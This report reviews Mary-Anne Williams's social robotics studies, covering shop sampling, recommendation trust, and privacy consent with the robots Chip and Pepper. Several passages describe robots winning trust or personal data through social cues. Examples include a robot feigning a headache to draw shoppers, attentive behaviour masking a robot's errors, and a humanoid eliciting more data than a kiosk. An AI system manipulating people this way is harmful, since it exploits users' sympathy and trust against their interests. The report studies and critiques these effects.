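# Mary-Anne Williams's social robotics research at the UTS Magic Lab

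## The Magic Lab, its partners and Williams's case for socially intelligent robots

Mary-Anne Williams is an Australian computer scientist who founded the Magic Lab, a robotics research group at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), and directed it for most of two decades. This report follows the lab's work from 2016 to 2020, when it put humanoid robots in front of shoppers, air passengers and hospital visitors and watched how people dealt with them. Williams came to robotics from logic, where her early research was on belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. Since 2020 she has worked at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where she holds a chair for innovation. UNSW's *Professor Mary-Anne Williams* lists a doctorate in artificial intelligence from 1994 and a master's degree in law from 2008.

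The lab, formally the Innovation and Enterprise Research Laboratory, dates from 2002, and its robots first played soccer. A UTS team first entered RoboCup, the international robot competition, in 2003. *UTS Unleashed! 2019 RoboCup@Home Social SPL* (Williams, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) credits the team with the first dodging and dribbling behaviours in its soccer league. The team later moved to RoboCup@Home, where robots do household tasks, and competed in a division in which every entrant programs the same model of robot. It came second in 2017 and 2018 and won in 2019. In the 2019 final, its robot talked with the "owner of the house" and searched the rooms for the owner's daughter, according to AIhub's *#RoboCup2019 @Home finals* (2019).

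### Terms, machines and money

A social robot is designed to interact with people through speech, gesture and other social behaviour. The World Economic Forum's *Human-robot interaction is coming. Are we ready for it?* (2025) defines social robots similarly, as machines with at least some autonomy that mimic human behaviour and communication. The Australian Research Council's *Creating next generation social robots* goes further, saying that such robots "have emotional and social intelligence". Emotional intelligence in robots was a research goal in 2016, and much of Williams's case rests on the complaint that robots lacked it.

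Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots behave towards each other, and of how to design for it. An HRI field study takes place in a working public space with ordinary visitors, rather than in a laboratory. Embodiment means having a physical body. A screen-based kiosk can run the same software as a robot but lacks the robot's body, so comparing the two shows what the body adds. Teleoperation is control by a hidden or remote person, which makes a robot seem more capable than its software.

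The lab's two main robots were Chip and the smaller Pepper. Chip was a REEM, a humanoid made by the Spanish firm PAL Robotics. It was 1.7 metres tall and weighed about 100 kg, and the trade magazine CIO Australia put its price at $300,000. It had stereo cameras for eyes, lasers for mapping, 16 ultrasound sensors for avoiding obstacles and a touch screen on its chest. By 2017 it could drive itself around, recognise faces, understand English and Mandarin, and give hugs and fist bumps. Pepper, made by SoftBank Robotics, has a tablet on its chest, which the UTS team used to display what the robot had just said. This helped in noisy rooms. The team preferred abstract animations to a cartoon face on the tablet, because a face on the chest would be in the wrong place.

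Visitors often expected more than either robot could do. William Judge, the Commonwealth Bank's robotics innovation manager, blamed science fiction and novelty. The roboticist Rodney Brooks partly blames the machine's shape, warning that a robot's appearance sets expectations about its abilities, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks*. The lab somewhat encouraged such hopes. STEM Women's *Mary-Anne Williams* gives her group's objective as "to bring science fiction to reality".

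In August 2016 the Commonwealth Bank, the property company Stockland, UTS and the Australian Technology Network of Universities (ATN), which included UTS, announced a partnership in social robotics. The Commonwealth Bank's *Leading Australian corporate-academic partnership shapes next generation of social robotics innovation* describes all four as investing but gives no sums. The bank contributed its robot, Chip, along with a robotics team and its Sydney Innovation Lab as a test site. It wanted to understand how such robots would affect its customers, and to connect its business clients with academics. Stockland saw possible uses in its shopping centres, logistics centres and retirement villages. The universities wanted access to an expensive robot and real sites, as well as projects for students. Williams called the project "a watershed moment" and spoke of the benefits to companies that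 wanted to lead the field.

The research also had public funding. According to the Australian Research Council, which funds university research, the team was using results from one of the council's Discovery Projects grants in the new partnership.

Judge co-authored the papers on the shopping centre, the airport and robot recommendations, and two on personal data. His employer owned the robot and had publicly said it was investing to keep Australia at the forefront of knowledge about such technology. This is a reason to trust counts of what people did more than the authors' views of a robot's commercial promise. It does not suggest that anyone distorted a result, and a company co-author knows the robot and the site better than most reviewers could. Williams and colleagues maintain that the partnerships left them free to publish original research and release their source code. Most of the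 papers also have a doctoral student or junior colleague as first author, so a finding from the trials does not necessarily reflect Williams's own views.

### Why problem-solving is not enough

Williams set out her argument in a July 2017 interview with CIO Australia, *Inside the 'Magic Lab' where robots learn how to manipulate our emotions*. Artificial intelligence had by then mastered tasks such as Go, but she believed that a robot that shares a corridor with people needs emotional intelligence, by which she meant some awareness of itself and of "its impact on others". She said it also needs social intelligence, the ability to interact, cooperate and convince people to help with things it cannot do alone, such as opening a door.

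She had set out the basis for this argument in a 2012 conference paper, *Robot Social Intelligence*. People have limited attention, strength and speed of reaction, and a robot working near them has to allow for those limits. She argued that people will not make up for a robot's social failings, so robots without social skill will not be accepted. Field studies can test this prediction. It seems slightly at odds with the 2017 interview, in which people make up for a robot's failings by opening doors for it. The two are consistent if people give a robot physical help because it has social skill.

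Williams gave the example of a robot that delivers office mail. It has a letter for you, but it rolls past you while you are having coffee with a colleague in the corridor and leaves the letter in your office or pigeonhole. The robot has solved the problem of delivering the letter, but Williams said you would find the same behaviour "fairly unforgivable" in a person. She compared a robot that can only solve problems to "a classical psychopath".

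To do better, the robot would have to recognise you, connect your face with the name on the envelope, judge whether an interruption was welcome and change its route. A sceptic could reply that these are four more problems to solve. An engineer could add a rule for handing over mail whenever the addressee is within two metres, and nobody would call that emotional intelligence. The example is stronger evidence that the designers drew the task too narrowly than that robots need a different kind of mind. It also has a drawback that Williams did not mention at that point, which is that a mail robot has to be able to identify everyone if it is to greet them all.

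The lab had already discussed psychopathy in *Socially Impaired Robots* (Vitale, Williams and Johnston, 2016), first presented in 2014. Vitale, Williams and Johnston divided social understanding into stages. A robot must notice a social cue, simulate it internally, call up a fitting emotional state, interpret the cue, and then regulate its own behaviour by that emotion and by social norms. They wrote that most robotics research covered only noticing and interpreting. They then compared the stages with the clinical literature on human disorders. On their reading, people with psychopathy notice and interpret others well but lack the emotional response, and so can use their understanding to manipulate. They linked autism to difficulty directing attention to social cues.

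Under that scheme, the mail robot is not a psychopath, because it fails at the noticing stage. A psychopathic robot would be far more capable, reading people accurately and getting what it needs from them without restraint. Vitale and colleagues proposed to supply that restraint by having robots simulate other people's feelings, but they did not build such a robot for the paper. They also conceded that the clinical evidence is more contested than their summary of it. The analogy has a gap too, because a robot in a shop, unlike a manipulative person, serves the shop's goals rather than its own, and simulated empathy would not change who sets those goals.

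### Reasonable and rational robots

In *Decision-Theoretic Human-Robot Interaction* (2016), Williams took a more formal approach based on choice theory, the mathematics of consistent choosing. She observed that designers mostly relied on scripts, which made robots predictable but "hopelessly inflexible". She wanted flexible robots that people could still anticipate, and thought people would find them enjoyable to work with, by which she meant legible, predictable, safe, fluent and effective.

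At any moment a robot has a set *A* of available actions and a preference relation > over them. Its choice set contains every action that no other available action beats:

*c*(*A*) = {*x* ∈ *A* : there is no *y* ∈ *A* with *y* > *x*}

Three conditions then test whether its choices are consistent. The mail robot, for example, could hand the letter over, leave it in the pigeonhole, or return it to reception.

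- **Contraction.** If the robot chooses to hand the letter over when all three options are open, it still does so when reception has closed.
- **Expansion.** If it would hand the letter over rather than use the pigeonhole, and rather than go back to reception, it hands the letter over when all three are open.
- **Revelation.** If it has ever chosen handing over when the pigeonhole was available, then it never chooses the pigeonhole, with handing over available, unless it counts handing over as an equally good choice.

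A robot that meets contraction and expansion is *reasonable*. One that meets revelation is *rational*. Every rational robot is also reasonable, but a robot can be reasonable without being rational. An example is a robot that would rather hand an item over than leave it at reception, but has no preference between the pigeonhole and either of those options. If it can use only the pigeonhole or reception, it treats both as acceptable. Once it can also hand the item over, the pigeonhole is still acceptable but reception is not. Someone who had learned that the robot treated the pigeonhole and reception as equals would now guess wrong.

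The paper's first formula for expansion is too strong. It requires that two actions chosen together from a small set be either both chosen or both rejected in any larger one. Combined with contraction, this already implies revelation, so the two grades become the same. Williams's later wording, which the example here follows, keeps them distinct.

Williams wrote that people could predict a reasonable robot some of the time and a rational one all of the time, as long as they knew its preferences. A shopper who meets a robot once would probably not know them. The paper also contains no experiment on whether people find such robots easier to predict or more pleasant to work with. A robot can also be consistent without being considerate. For example, a mail robot that always goes to the pigeonhole, whoever it passes on the way, satisfies all three conditions. Williams left reasoning about other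 people's minds to future work. She wrote that a rational robot should maximise its success at the task its designers had deployed it for.

### Persuasion, privacy and real robots

An obvious worry about Williams's programme is that a robot skilled at winning sympathy and help could exploit the people who give it. The word "manipulate" appears in the headline and text of the 2017 article, but it is the journalist's. Williams said "persuasion", and explained that a robot has to engage people and "communicate what the problem is for which you need help". She was describing an open request, such as a robot asking someone to hold a door, where the person can see what help is needed and can refuse.

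Her distinction holds for doors but is less secure where people cannot see what their help is for or who gains by it. Williams noted in 2016 that people who understand a system well explain it by its mechanism, while people with little idea how it works explain it by what it "wants". If she was right, the people who sympathise most readily with a robot will be those least able to judge whether it warrants sympathy. However, *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception in Socially Assistive Robots*, in the 2021 proceedings of HRI, the field's main conference, found that human-like qualities were important to how assistive robots work and that the ethical risk was fairly low overall. It proposed letting users adjust those qualities, which is sensible for a robot someone lives with but harder to arrange for one in a shopping centre.

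Williams's partial answer was to limit what robots know. She told CIO Australia that designers had to balance privacy against the service people want, and that many robots would meet a person only once. "Do you want them all to know who you are?" she asked. By 2019 her team was calling privacy a basic human right and promising to let users control how a robot collects, shares and stores their information. These limits would do a lot to protect people from a robot that builds a profile of them to use later, but little about pressure in the moment, because a robot can play on a stranger's sympathy without knowing the stranger's name. Williams and Siddharth Agrawal did study a blunter kind of pressure at the lab, looking at whether people obey a robot security guard and whether they obey an aggressive robot.

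She also held that philosophers who discuss robot ethics without real robots are left with "very abstract questions", and that the questions "change dramatically" once there is a robot in the room. She has a point, because Judge reported that the tactics a person would use to attract shoppers' attention did not work for Chip, and few people would have predicted that without trying them on a robot. But Williams's own question about robots knowing who you are can be asked without a robot, and the 2014 paper on psychopathy did not need one either.

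Studies with real robots can also produce unreliable results. *Challenges and Opportunities for Replication Science in HRI*, also in the 2021 proceedings, retested a finding from 40 participants that people trust a robot more when they take part in its task by pressing a button. The effect did not appear with 140 people and a similar robot, or with 200 people and the original robot. In every study, however, participants trusted imagined future robots far less in social roles than in non-social ones. The presence of a physical robot may have affected this result too, since the difference was about half as large in the online version, which used videos. Distrust of social robots is the problem Williams set out to solve, but it might also be a fair judgement.

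### Williams since 2020

After her move to UNSW, Williams gave a keynote at the 2021 HRI conference on designing robots with social intelligence. In her abstract, which is bolder than the 2017 interview, she described social intelligence as "all about power and influence", and also about privacy, trust, ethical decisions and happiness. She asked what would happen if robots could take the initiative and "purposefully persuade you to believe something new". Changing people's beliefs goes well beyond asking for help with a door, and the abstract offers no rule for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable influence.

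At the same conference, she and three UTS colleagues, Sarita Herse, Jonathan Vitale and Benjamin Johnston, presented a more cautious paper on trust. They treated too much trust as a problem, as well as too little, because people who trust a machine too much over-rely on it. Using an adapted version of the Trust Game, an economics experiment in which a player decides how much to entrust to a partner, they found that people's initial trust in an artificial agent predicted how well they did on a shared task. On this view, designers should aim for trust that matches what the machine can do. That is a better safeguard against exploitation than anything in the 2017 interview.

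The keynote is her latest known statement specifically about social robots. Her 2023 media articles listed by UNSW are about business AI and decision-making. Stanford Law School's *Mary-Anne Williams* describes research on AI agents that align with human values, expectations and preferences and collaborate safely with people. She does not seem to have withdrawn any part of her earlier case, but the emphasis has changed. Her 2016 theory focused on the robot's preferences, which people had to learn in order to predict its behaviour, whereas her current work requires the agent to fit people's preferences.

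## Winning attention and trust: the shopping-centre trial and the recommendation studies

Williams had predicted that people would not accept robots that lacked social skill. The lab's shopping-centre trial came close to testing this by giving one robot the same job with and without the ability to respond to the people around it. In *Would You Like to Sample?* (2017), Tonkin, Vitale and colleagues had the robot Chip and a human promoter each offer free chocolates to shoppers at a Stockland centre. The seven authors included Williams, her doctoral student Meg Tonkin, one Stockland employee and two Commonwealth Bank employees.

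Tonkin and colleagues defined engagement as the process by which people start, maintain and end a perceived connection with each other. HRI researchers usually measure it with questionnaires or by tracking gaze and posture. They wanted a measure that a business would care about, so they counted the shoppers who took a chocolate, much as a website counts clicks. A researcher logged the time of every sample in a phone app, without telling the shoppers. Someone who took several chocolates counted once, and someone who walked up, looked and left did not count.

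### Four sessions with free chocolate

Chip and the promoter followed the same three-step routine. To start an engagement, Chip turned its head from side to side, waved and called out a greeting such as "Welcome shoppers! This is your lucky day!" To maintain it, Chip pointed at the chocolates, looked down at them and invited people to have one. To end it, Chip turned away, thanked people and gestured towards the exit, where they could fill in a survey.

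In its passive session, Chip stayed in one place behind a rope barrier and ran through this routine automatically, pausing for about ten seconds between steps, whether or not anyone was there. The promoter was a woman in her thirties with more than four years of sales experience. In her passive session, she also stood behind a barrier and was told to avoid eye contact and not to deal with shoppers directly. If someone asked her for directions, a researcher answered.

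For the active sessions, the researchers removed the barrier so that the robot and the promoter could turn to shoppers, move towards them and time the routine to suit. A person teleoperated Chip, so its active session is not evidence of what its own software could do.

Each session lasted 90 minutes. Chip worked on one weekday, passively from 9.45am and actively from 12.45pm, and the promoter worked the same hours on another weekday. Most customers at those times were elderly people and mothers with small children.

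| Session | Shoppers who took a sample | Median gap between samples | Mean gap | Standard deviation of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive human | 30 | 132 s | 180 s | 207 s |
| Passive robot | 46 | 78 s | 119 s | 166 s |
| Active human | 50 | 70 s | 106 s | 127 s |
| Active robot | 31 | 31 s | 178 s | 293 s |

The researchers had expected active engagement to help both Chip and the promoter. The promoter reached two-thirds more people when she was free to engage with them, but Chip reached a third fewer. Over the two sessions, Chip reached 77 people and the promoter reached 80.

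Tonkin and colleagues concluded that a robot could do this job about as well as a person. Chip's 53% lead in their passive sessions overstates the robot's advantage, because the promoter had been told to ignore people, which no shop would ask of its staff. It is fairer to compare each at its best, which gives 46 for the passive robot and 50 for the active promoter.

### Selfies, crowds and lulls

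The gaps between samples help explain why the active robot fell behind. Its median gap was 31 seconds, by far the lowest of the four sessions, but its mean gap was 178 seconds because Chip gave out chocolates in bursts with long lulls in between. When the researchers counted samples taken within seven seconds of each other, they found larger clusters and longer empty stretches for the active robot than in any other session.

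The researchers attributed the bursts to group influence. A shopper who approaches a promoter risks wasting time, looking foolish or feeling obliged to buy something, and psychologists have found that people accept more risk in a group than alone. A few people gathered round the robot would therefore make others more willing to join them. To explain the lulls, the researchers noted that many shoppers had approached Chip for a selfie, which it agreed to pose for, and then left without a chocolate. They thought the robot's apparent intelligence had distracted people from its task.

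This seems plausible, but the team did not count the people who approached and took nothing, so the data don't show whether selfies reduced the number of chocolates taken. The count of samples was also much narrower than the paper's definition of engagement, which is starting, maintaining and ending a connection. A family that spent five minutes posing with a robot would meet that definition, but would not be counted if they took no chocolate. Chip could therefore have been the most engaging of the four performers in the ordinary sense, even though it gave away nearly the fewest chocolates.

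The authors proposed pairing the robot with a person, so that the robot would attract shoppers and the person would manage the crowd and steer it towards the samples. They also noted that Chip could have asked people to take a chocolate before posing with them. They tested neither idea. Handing out chocolates made little use of the $300,000 robot's abilities. Three years later, in her doctoral thesis, *Socially responsible design for social robots in public spaces*, Tonkin (2020) still held that a robot could do a job requiring social engagement, but she now thought organisations might get more value from applications that combined a robot's social, physical and digital abilities.

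### How firm is the result?

Each combination of performer and style ran only once, so any other difference between the sessions could have affected the counts. The robot and the promoter worked on different days, the passive sessions were always in the morning, and only the passive sessions had a rope barrier. The centre's records showed similar numbers of customers at the chosen times, but those customers may still have differed in how hungry or hurried they were.

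Time of day alone cannot explain the reversal, because the promoter did better after midday and the robot did worse. The barrier might explain it. A rope keeps people away from a robot they would like to touch or pose with, and perhaps leaves them little to do except take a chocolate. With a promoter, the rope mainly separates her from her customers. Chip's novelty could also have worn off during the day, although some shoppers would already have seen it at a televised event in the centre a few days earlier.

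The published statistics make the finding look firmer than it is. The authors divided each session into 27 slots of 200 seconds and subtracted a fitted starting value from the running total of samples at the end of each slot. They ran an analysis of variance (ANOVA) on the resulting 108 numbers to test whether the group averages differed by more than chance would produce. It gave a very strong interaction between performer and style, with F(1, 104) = 22.46 and p < 0.0001. But ANOVA assumes independent observations, and each running total includes all the earlier ones. Using 100-second slots would have doubled the number of data points and made the p value far smaller, with the same 157 shoppers.

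A cruder but sounder check uses only the four counts. In the passive sessions the robot reached 46/30, or 1.53, times as many people as the promoter. In the active sessions it reached 31/50, or 0.62, times as many. If the change of style had affected both performers equally, the two ratios would be the same, and dividing one by the other would give 1. In fact it gives

(46 × 50) / (30 × 31) ≈ 2.5

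The natural logarithm of this figure is about 0.91. If shoppers act independently, its standard error is √(1/46 + 1/50 + 1/30 + 1/31), or about 0.33, which puts the result about 2.8 standard errors from no effect. Chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred trials.

But shoppers in a crowd do not act independently, and the gaps can be used to correct roughly for this. When people arrive independently, the standard deviation of the gaps is about equal to their mean. For the active robot it was 1.6 times the mean. Multiplying each term under the square root by the square of that session's ratio raises the standard error to about 0.45 and lowers z to about 2.0, close to the usual threshold of 1.96. This correction still assumes that the length of each gap is independent of the one before it.

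The evidence for the most surprising claim, that active engagement harmed the robot, is weaker still. It rests on a comparison of 46 shoppers with 31, which gives a z of only 1.7 even if they all acted independently. The trial offers moderate evidence that the active sessions suited the promoter better than the robot, but little evidence that they hurt the robot. It also cannot separate the effect of Chip's behaviour from that of the rope.

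### Robots in other shops

Chip performed about as well as a human, but Fabio, a robot in an Edinburgh supermarket, gave away far fewer samples than the staff did.

A later Japanese study has much more data. In *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall*, Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues (2021) put a 30-centimetre robot called Sota on a table in an Osaka mall in the summer of 2019, where more than 65,000 people walked past it. Sota ran without an operator, and it did not try to understand speech because the mall was too noisy. It tried to attract people in three ways. In the active version it raised its hand, greeted them and asked them to talk to it. In the two passive versions it either sang and danced, or acted as if it had a headache and muttered that it was in trouble. Once someone stopped, it talked about one of the mall's shops for up to 26 seconds,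 and those who stayed to the end got a voucher for a bottle of water.

The greeting stopped 5.7% of passers-by, the dance 7.7% and the headache 10.6%. Only 26% of the adults and families who stopped for the dance stayed for the voucher, compared with 42% for the headache. Okafuji and colleagues suggested that people who had come for fun lost interest when the robot began to advertise. Tonkin's team believed something similar about the selfies. Like the chocolate trial, the study found that a robot can attract more people by waiting for them than by addressing them. However, the "active" behaviour was more limited here, because Sota could only call out from its table, while Chip could move towards people and respond to them.

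Four people with experience of handing out flyers each did the same job for one day that November. They stopped between 0.8% and 4.1% of passers-by, fewer than the robot did with any of its three behaviours. But they gave vouchers to between 44% and 86% of the people they stopped, a higher share than the robot ever did. These results are good indirect support for the pairing Tonkin's team proposed, in which the robot attracts people and a human then takes over, although nobody in Osaka tried the two together.

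Groups mattered in Osaka too, accounting for roughly nine in ten of the times anyone heard Sota's message to the end. This is another reason not to treat shoppers as independent.

The robot Sota's most effective behaviour was pretending to have a headache to advertise a shop, whereas Williams had talked about robots that tell people openly what help they need.

### Restaurant advice from a robot

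Accepting a free chocolate requires very little trust. In 2018 the lab turned to restaurant recommendations, where a person who follows bad advice gets a bad meal. Sarita Herse led two studies, and Williams co-authored both.

*Bon Appetit! Robot Persuasion for Food Recommendation* (Herse, Vitale and colleagues, 2018) compared a human, a robot and an information kiosk as advisers. It was a vignette experiment, so participants responded to a set scenario and their choices had no real consequences. The type of adviser significantly affected how persuasive the advice was, but only with a specific recommendation sentence. The researchers called the results preliminary and suggested that human-like features may boost persuasion, depending on the recommendation. Because the effect depended on the wording, it needs to be replicated before a shop buys a robot on the basis of it.

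The other study, *Do You Trust Me, Blindly?* (Herse, Vitale and colleagues, 2018), introduced risk by using a system that deliberately recommended something less than the best option. The researchers noted that earlier experiments had used systems that recommended the best option available. They varied whether the recommender had a robot's body, and whether it involved users by asking about their preferences and explaining itself, which they called preference elicitation. They measured trust by what users decided and how credible they found the source.

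The body had no detectable effect on trust, but preference elicitation increased it significantly. Herse and colleagues combined the questions with the explanations, so their result does not show which of the two mattered. It does suggest a risk for users, because a few questions about their tastes can apparently make them trust a recommender more, even when its recommendation is not the best one. Herse and colleagues wrote that the findings had implications for marketing and health promotion, though marketers and public health officials might use them very differently.

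Later evidence on whether a physical body helps is mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites studies in which people rated a physical robot more highly than an on-screen character, and were more willing to continue with a robot than with a speaker after the system had failed. But in *Effects of Communication Channels on Explainable Food Recommendation Systems*, Koçyiğit, Buzcu and colleagues found that a robot made people less likely to accept advice. They recommended recipes to 47 people at a Turkish university, 22 using only a tablet and 25 using a tablet with a talking humanoid robot. The system chose and explained the recipes in the same way for both groups. The tablet-only group accepted 95% of the recommendations, compared with 68% in the robot group. The tablet-only group also gave more feedback, an average of 14.7 responses compared with 6.5.

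The robot in that experiment was slow and sometimes frustrating, and people had to speak to it instead of tapping a screen. The result may therefore reflect the conversation more than the robot's body, although a business that buys a talking robot gets both the conversation and the body.

Generative AI lets robots converse more freely. In a small pilot, *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), participants complied with 22 of a robot's 36 attempts to persuade them to reallocate resources. They complied with 9 of 12 attempts when the robot wore clothes and had knowledge about itself, and with 6 of 12 when it had neither. The pilot was too small to show that the clothes or the self-knowledge caused the difference.

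### From winning trust to adjusting it

The 2018 papers looked at what makes a robot more persuasive or more trusted. In their later work on recommenders, Herse, Vitale and Williams studied how to keep trust at a suitable level. In the study that used the Trust Game, *Using Trust to Determine User Decision Making & Task Outcome* (2021), correct assistance on a hard task raised people's performance to about the level they reached unaided on an easy one, so people who distrust a good adviser lose a real benefit.

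Herse, Vitale and Williams (2023), in *Using agent features to influence user trust, decision making and task outcome*, then looked for ways to change trust during a task. In an online experiment, a recommender showed a disclaimer, asked the user for more information, or did neither. They analysed people's choices with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell good advice from bad separately from the inclination to accept advice, because someone who accepts nearly all advice will follow the good advice too, even if they can't recognise it. Participants changed their minds to follow the recommender more often on hard items, whichever version they had. The disclaimer and the request could both shift trust, but the direction and size of the shift depended on which was used and how difficult the task was, so a designer can't assume that adding a warning will make people suitably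 cautious.

The team responded by letting the software choose when to use each feature. Herse, Vitale and Williams (2024), in *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when something important is hidden, in this case the user's trust. The software estimates how much the user trusts it, updates the estimate from what the user does, and picks the disclaimer, the request or neither, depending on which should give the best result on the task. In simulation this gave the highest accuracy, followed by a version with no features and then one that used them at random, so badly timed disclaimers and requests were worse than none. Because the users were also simulated, it remains open whether real people's trust would follow the model.

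The method is also a form of influence, because the software acts on its user's state of mind. It is benign because the software's goal is an accurate result for the user, but a retailer could give similar software the goal of selling more.

A recent experiment suggests that trust in a robot may be hard to keep in line with its performance. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, asked 80 students to work with a robot dog to find cubes outdoors that held the key to a coded message. The dog, controlled by a hidden researcher, found useful cubes for some students and made frequent mistakes for others. Separately, the researchers varied how attentive it was. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and hung its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react.

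The dog's mistakes substantially reduced the students' trust in its competence when it was inattentive, but when it was attentive, students with the error-prone dog reported about as much trust as those with the competent one. This resembles the 2018 restaurant result, in which a recommender gained trust by showing interest in the user even though its advice was second-rate. The students' trust was self-reported, and the only risk to them was a longer search. But they had worked alongside the dog and checked its cubes themselves, so they had direct evidence of its mistakes, and a disclaimer that it was sometimes wrong would have added little.

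## Asking for personal data: the robot, the kiosk and the Startup Hub

People give up little when they take a restaurant tip or search for cubes with a robot dog. They give up more to a robot that greets returning visitors by name, because it has to store their faces or some other proof of who they are. The cameras that let a robot respond to people can also track them.

In *Privacy First*, Tonkin, Vitale and colleagues (2019) followed the legal scholar Ryan Calo in calling robots "powerful surveillance devices". They noted that European rules require explicit consent before anyone collects face data, and expected other countries to tighten their own rules. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts robots with phones, where people use familiar apps with their own privacy controls. Someone who meets a robot may not know which company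 owns it, or whether software or a remote operator is running it, which makes it harder to give consent sensibly.

The lab's privacy studies rely on a few terms. Transparency means telling users how a system will process and store their data. Privacy by design means addressing privacy while planning a system, by working out what personal information it will collect, where that information will go and what could go wrong. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory, holds that people judge a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For example, a receptionist who remembers your face is doing her job well, but she breaks a norm if she sends your bank a list of your visits, even though she already knew everything on it.

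### The same request from a robot and a kiosk

The lab's first privacy experiment compared the personal information people would give a robot with what they would give a screen. In the published plan, *Privacy by Design in Machine Learning Data Collection*, Vitale, Tonkin and colleagues (2017) predicted that a robot's body would improve the user experience with or without a privacy notice, and that a notice would reduce people's concerns. They expected the combination to reduce concerns significantly, "thus maximising the amount of personal information" that users provided. This is an odd goal for privacy by design, which most people would expect to limit what a system collects. It makes more sense for an organisation that wants customers to enrol in a face recognition system and is losing those who feel uneasy about it. Judge, of the Commonwealth Bank, co-wrote the paper.

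Some participants met Chip, which spoke and gestured, and others used a kiosk with the same capabilities and sequence of steps. On each device, some people saw a notice explaining how the system would process and store their data, and others did not. The system first asked for consent to enrol the person's face, then asked them to connect a Facebook account, which can reveal far more than a face. The researchers recorded who agreed to each request and how long people took to respond, and they measured several aspects of user experience.

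They published the results in two papers. *Embodiment, privacy and social robots* (Tonkin, Vitale and colleagues, 2017) compares the two devices, and *Be More Transparent and Users Will Like You* (Vitale, Tonkin and colleagues, 2018) examines the effect of the notice.

| Comparison | Effect on the personal information people gave |
|---|---|
| Robot and kiosk, both with the notice | Significantly more to the robot |
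| Robot and kiosk, both without the notice | No significant difference |
| Robot with and without the notice | No significant difference |
| Kiosk with and without the notice | No significant difference |

The notice did make the user experience significantly better on both devices.

Tonkin and colleagues suggested that a robot's body may make people more tolerant of risk and less worried about privacy, because they treat the machine partly as a person. That could be right, but people can agree to a request while still worrying about privacy. They might consent more readily to a robot than to a kiosk because it seems rude to refuse a machine that is looking at them, or because they are curious about what it will do next.

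The abstracts of both papers report only separate comparisons of the robot and the kiosk, with the notice and without it. A significant result in one comparison and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the notice gave the robot its advantage. To show that, the researchers would need evidence of an interaction, meaning that the gap between robot and kiosk was larger with the notice than without it.

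Suppose there are 25 people in each group. With the notice, 18 consent to the robot and 10 to the kiosk; without it, 16 consent to the robot and 11 to the kiosk. A standard test finds a significant difference between the devices with the notice (p ≈ 0.02) but not without it (p ≈ 0.16). The gap between the devices is 32 percentage points with the notice and 20 without it. The 12-point difference between those gaps has a standard error of about 19, so it could easily be chance. The notice also makes no significant difference on either device. These made-up figures match every line of the table above, so that pattern can arise without a real interaction between notice and device.

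Both papers describe the same experiment, which they call exploratory, so the second does not replicate the first. The firmest conclusion is that Chip obtained more personal information than an equivalent kiosk when both gave the notice, but it is still unknown whether the notice contributed to that.

### A notice that reassures

The 2018 result is welcome for organisations, because privacy law in major jurisdictions already obliges them to explain their data collection and obtain consent, and Vitale and colleagues found that doing so also improves the user experience. It is less comforting for users, because a privacy notice is supposed to help them decide what to disclose, and here it made the system more pleasant without detectably changing what they disclosed.

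An innocent explanation may be that most people were content to share their data anyway and liked being treated with respect. They would then have made the same choice with better information, which is an improvement even if the totals don't change. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. But the presence of a notice can itself mislead people. The privacy researcher Kirsten Martin has argued that consumers read privacy notices as more protective than they are. On that account, people see that there is a policy, assume it contains the protections they would want, and become less cautious.

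People's disclosure choices don't show which of these explanations is right. It would help to ask people afterwards what the notice said, and to give some of them a notice describing clearly bad practices. If they liked the system just as much after reading that its owner would sell their face data, the notice would be influencing them by its presence rather than its content.

Vitale and colleagues ended with recommendations for privacy policymakers. The most important finding for policymakers is that the kiosk raised significantly more privacy concerns than the robot when both gave the same information. Laws that prescribe the content of a privacy notice are based on the assumption that the content has much the same effect however it is delivered. If people worry less when a talking humanoid delivers the notice, regulators have some reason to limit what a robot may ask for, in addition to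 prescribing what it must disclose. However, one exploratory experiment is weak support for a new rule, and the reduced worry is a problem only if people had good reason to worry.

### Registering with Pepper

By 2019 the team was also dealing with reluctant users by letting them give less personal data. The study took place at the Sydney Startup Hub, a government-managed centre for new companies, where the researchers hoped to offer personalised services through a Pepper robot. Using a design method they had developed at an airport, they concluded that they had to solve the registration problem before offering any service. All nine authors, including Williams, worked at UTS, and government research schemes and the university funded the work.

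Pepper stood beside the reception desk from 10am to 5pm for seven working days. It ran without an operator, although researchers sat nearby. A banner behind it carried the university's logo. When someone came within about 1.2 metres, Pepper greeted them and invited them to take part. Those interested read a consent form on its tablet and gave their names. Pepper then explained how its face recognition worked and what would happen to the data, and described the alternative, which was to show the robot a QR code on a phone.

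People who chose face recognition looked into the camera in Pepper's forehead. Pepper stored the faces locally and never sent them over the internet. Those who chose the code skipped the camera, but the robot would not recognise them automatically on later visits. Both groups then gave an email address and received a link to a website, where they had to finish registering before they could use any services.

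Of the 103 people who got far enough to hear about face recognition, 78 registered their face, 18 chose the QR code and 7 left. The researchers tested the split between face and code against chance and found p < 0.01, but this shows only that people were not choosing at random, which was already unlikely. Their pilot study is a more useful comparison. They showed 274 online participants a video of Pepper and asked them to imagine it giving access to services at work, and 74% also chose face recognition.

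The figures cover only the 103 people who stopped for Pepper and agreed to join the study. They leave out anyone who disliked cameras and walked straight past, or who read the consent form and declined, so the seven who left are not a full count of the people Pepper put off.

### Did the QR code keep people in?

Tonkin and colleagues credited the QR code with a "critical role" in increasing the number of users. They reasoned that if face recognition had been the only option, the 18 people who chose the code might also have left. That would have raised the number leaving from 7 to 25, or 24.27% of the 103.

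They say only that this may have happened, and they never ran a version without the code. Some of the 18 probably preferred the code only slightly and would have accepted a face scan if they had to. The true figure could also be higher than 24%. Having an alternative can make people more comfortable with the main option, so some of the 78 may have agreed to a face scan partly because they were free to refuse. Offering only face recognition on randomly chosen days would have settled the question, but it would have meant turning some people away.

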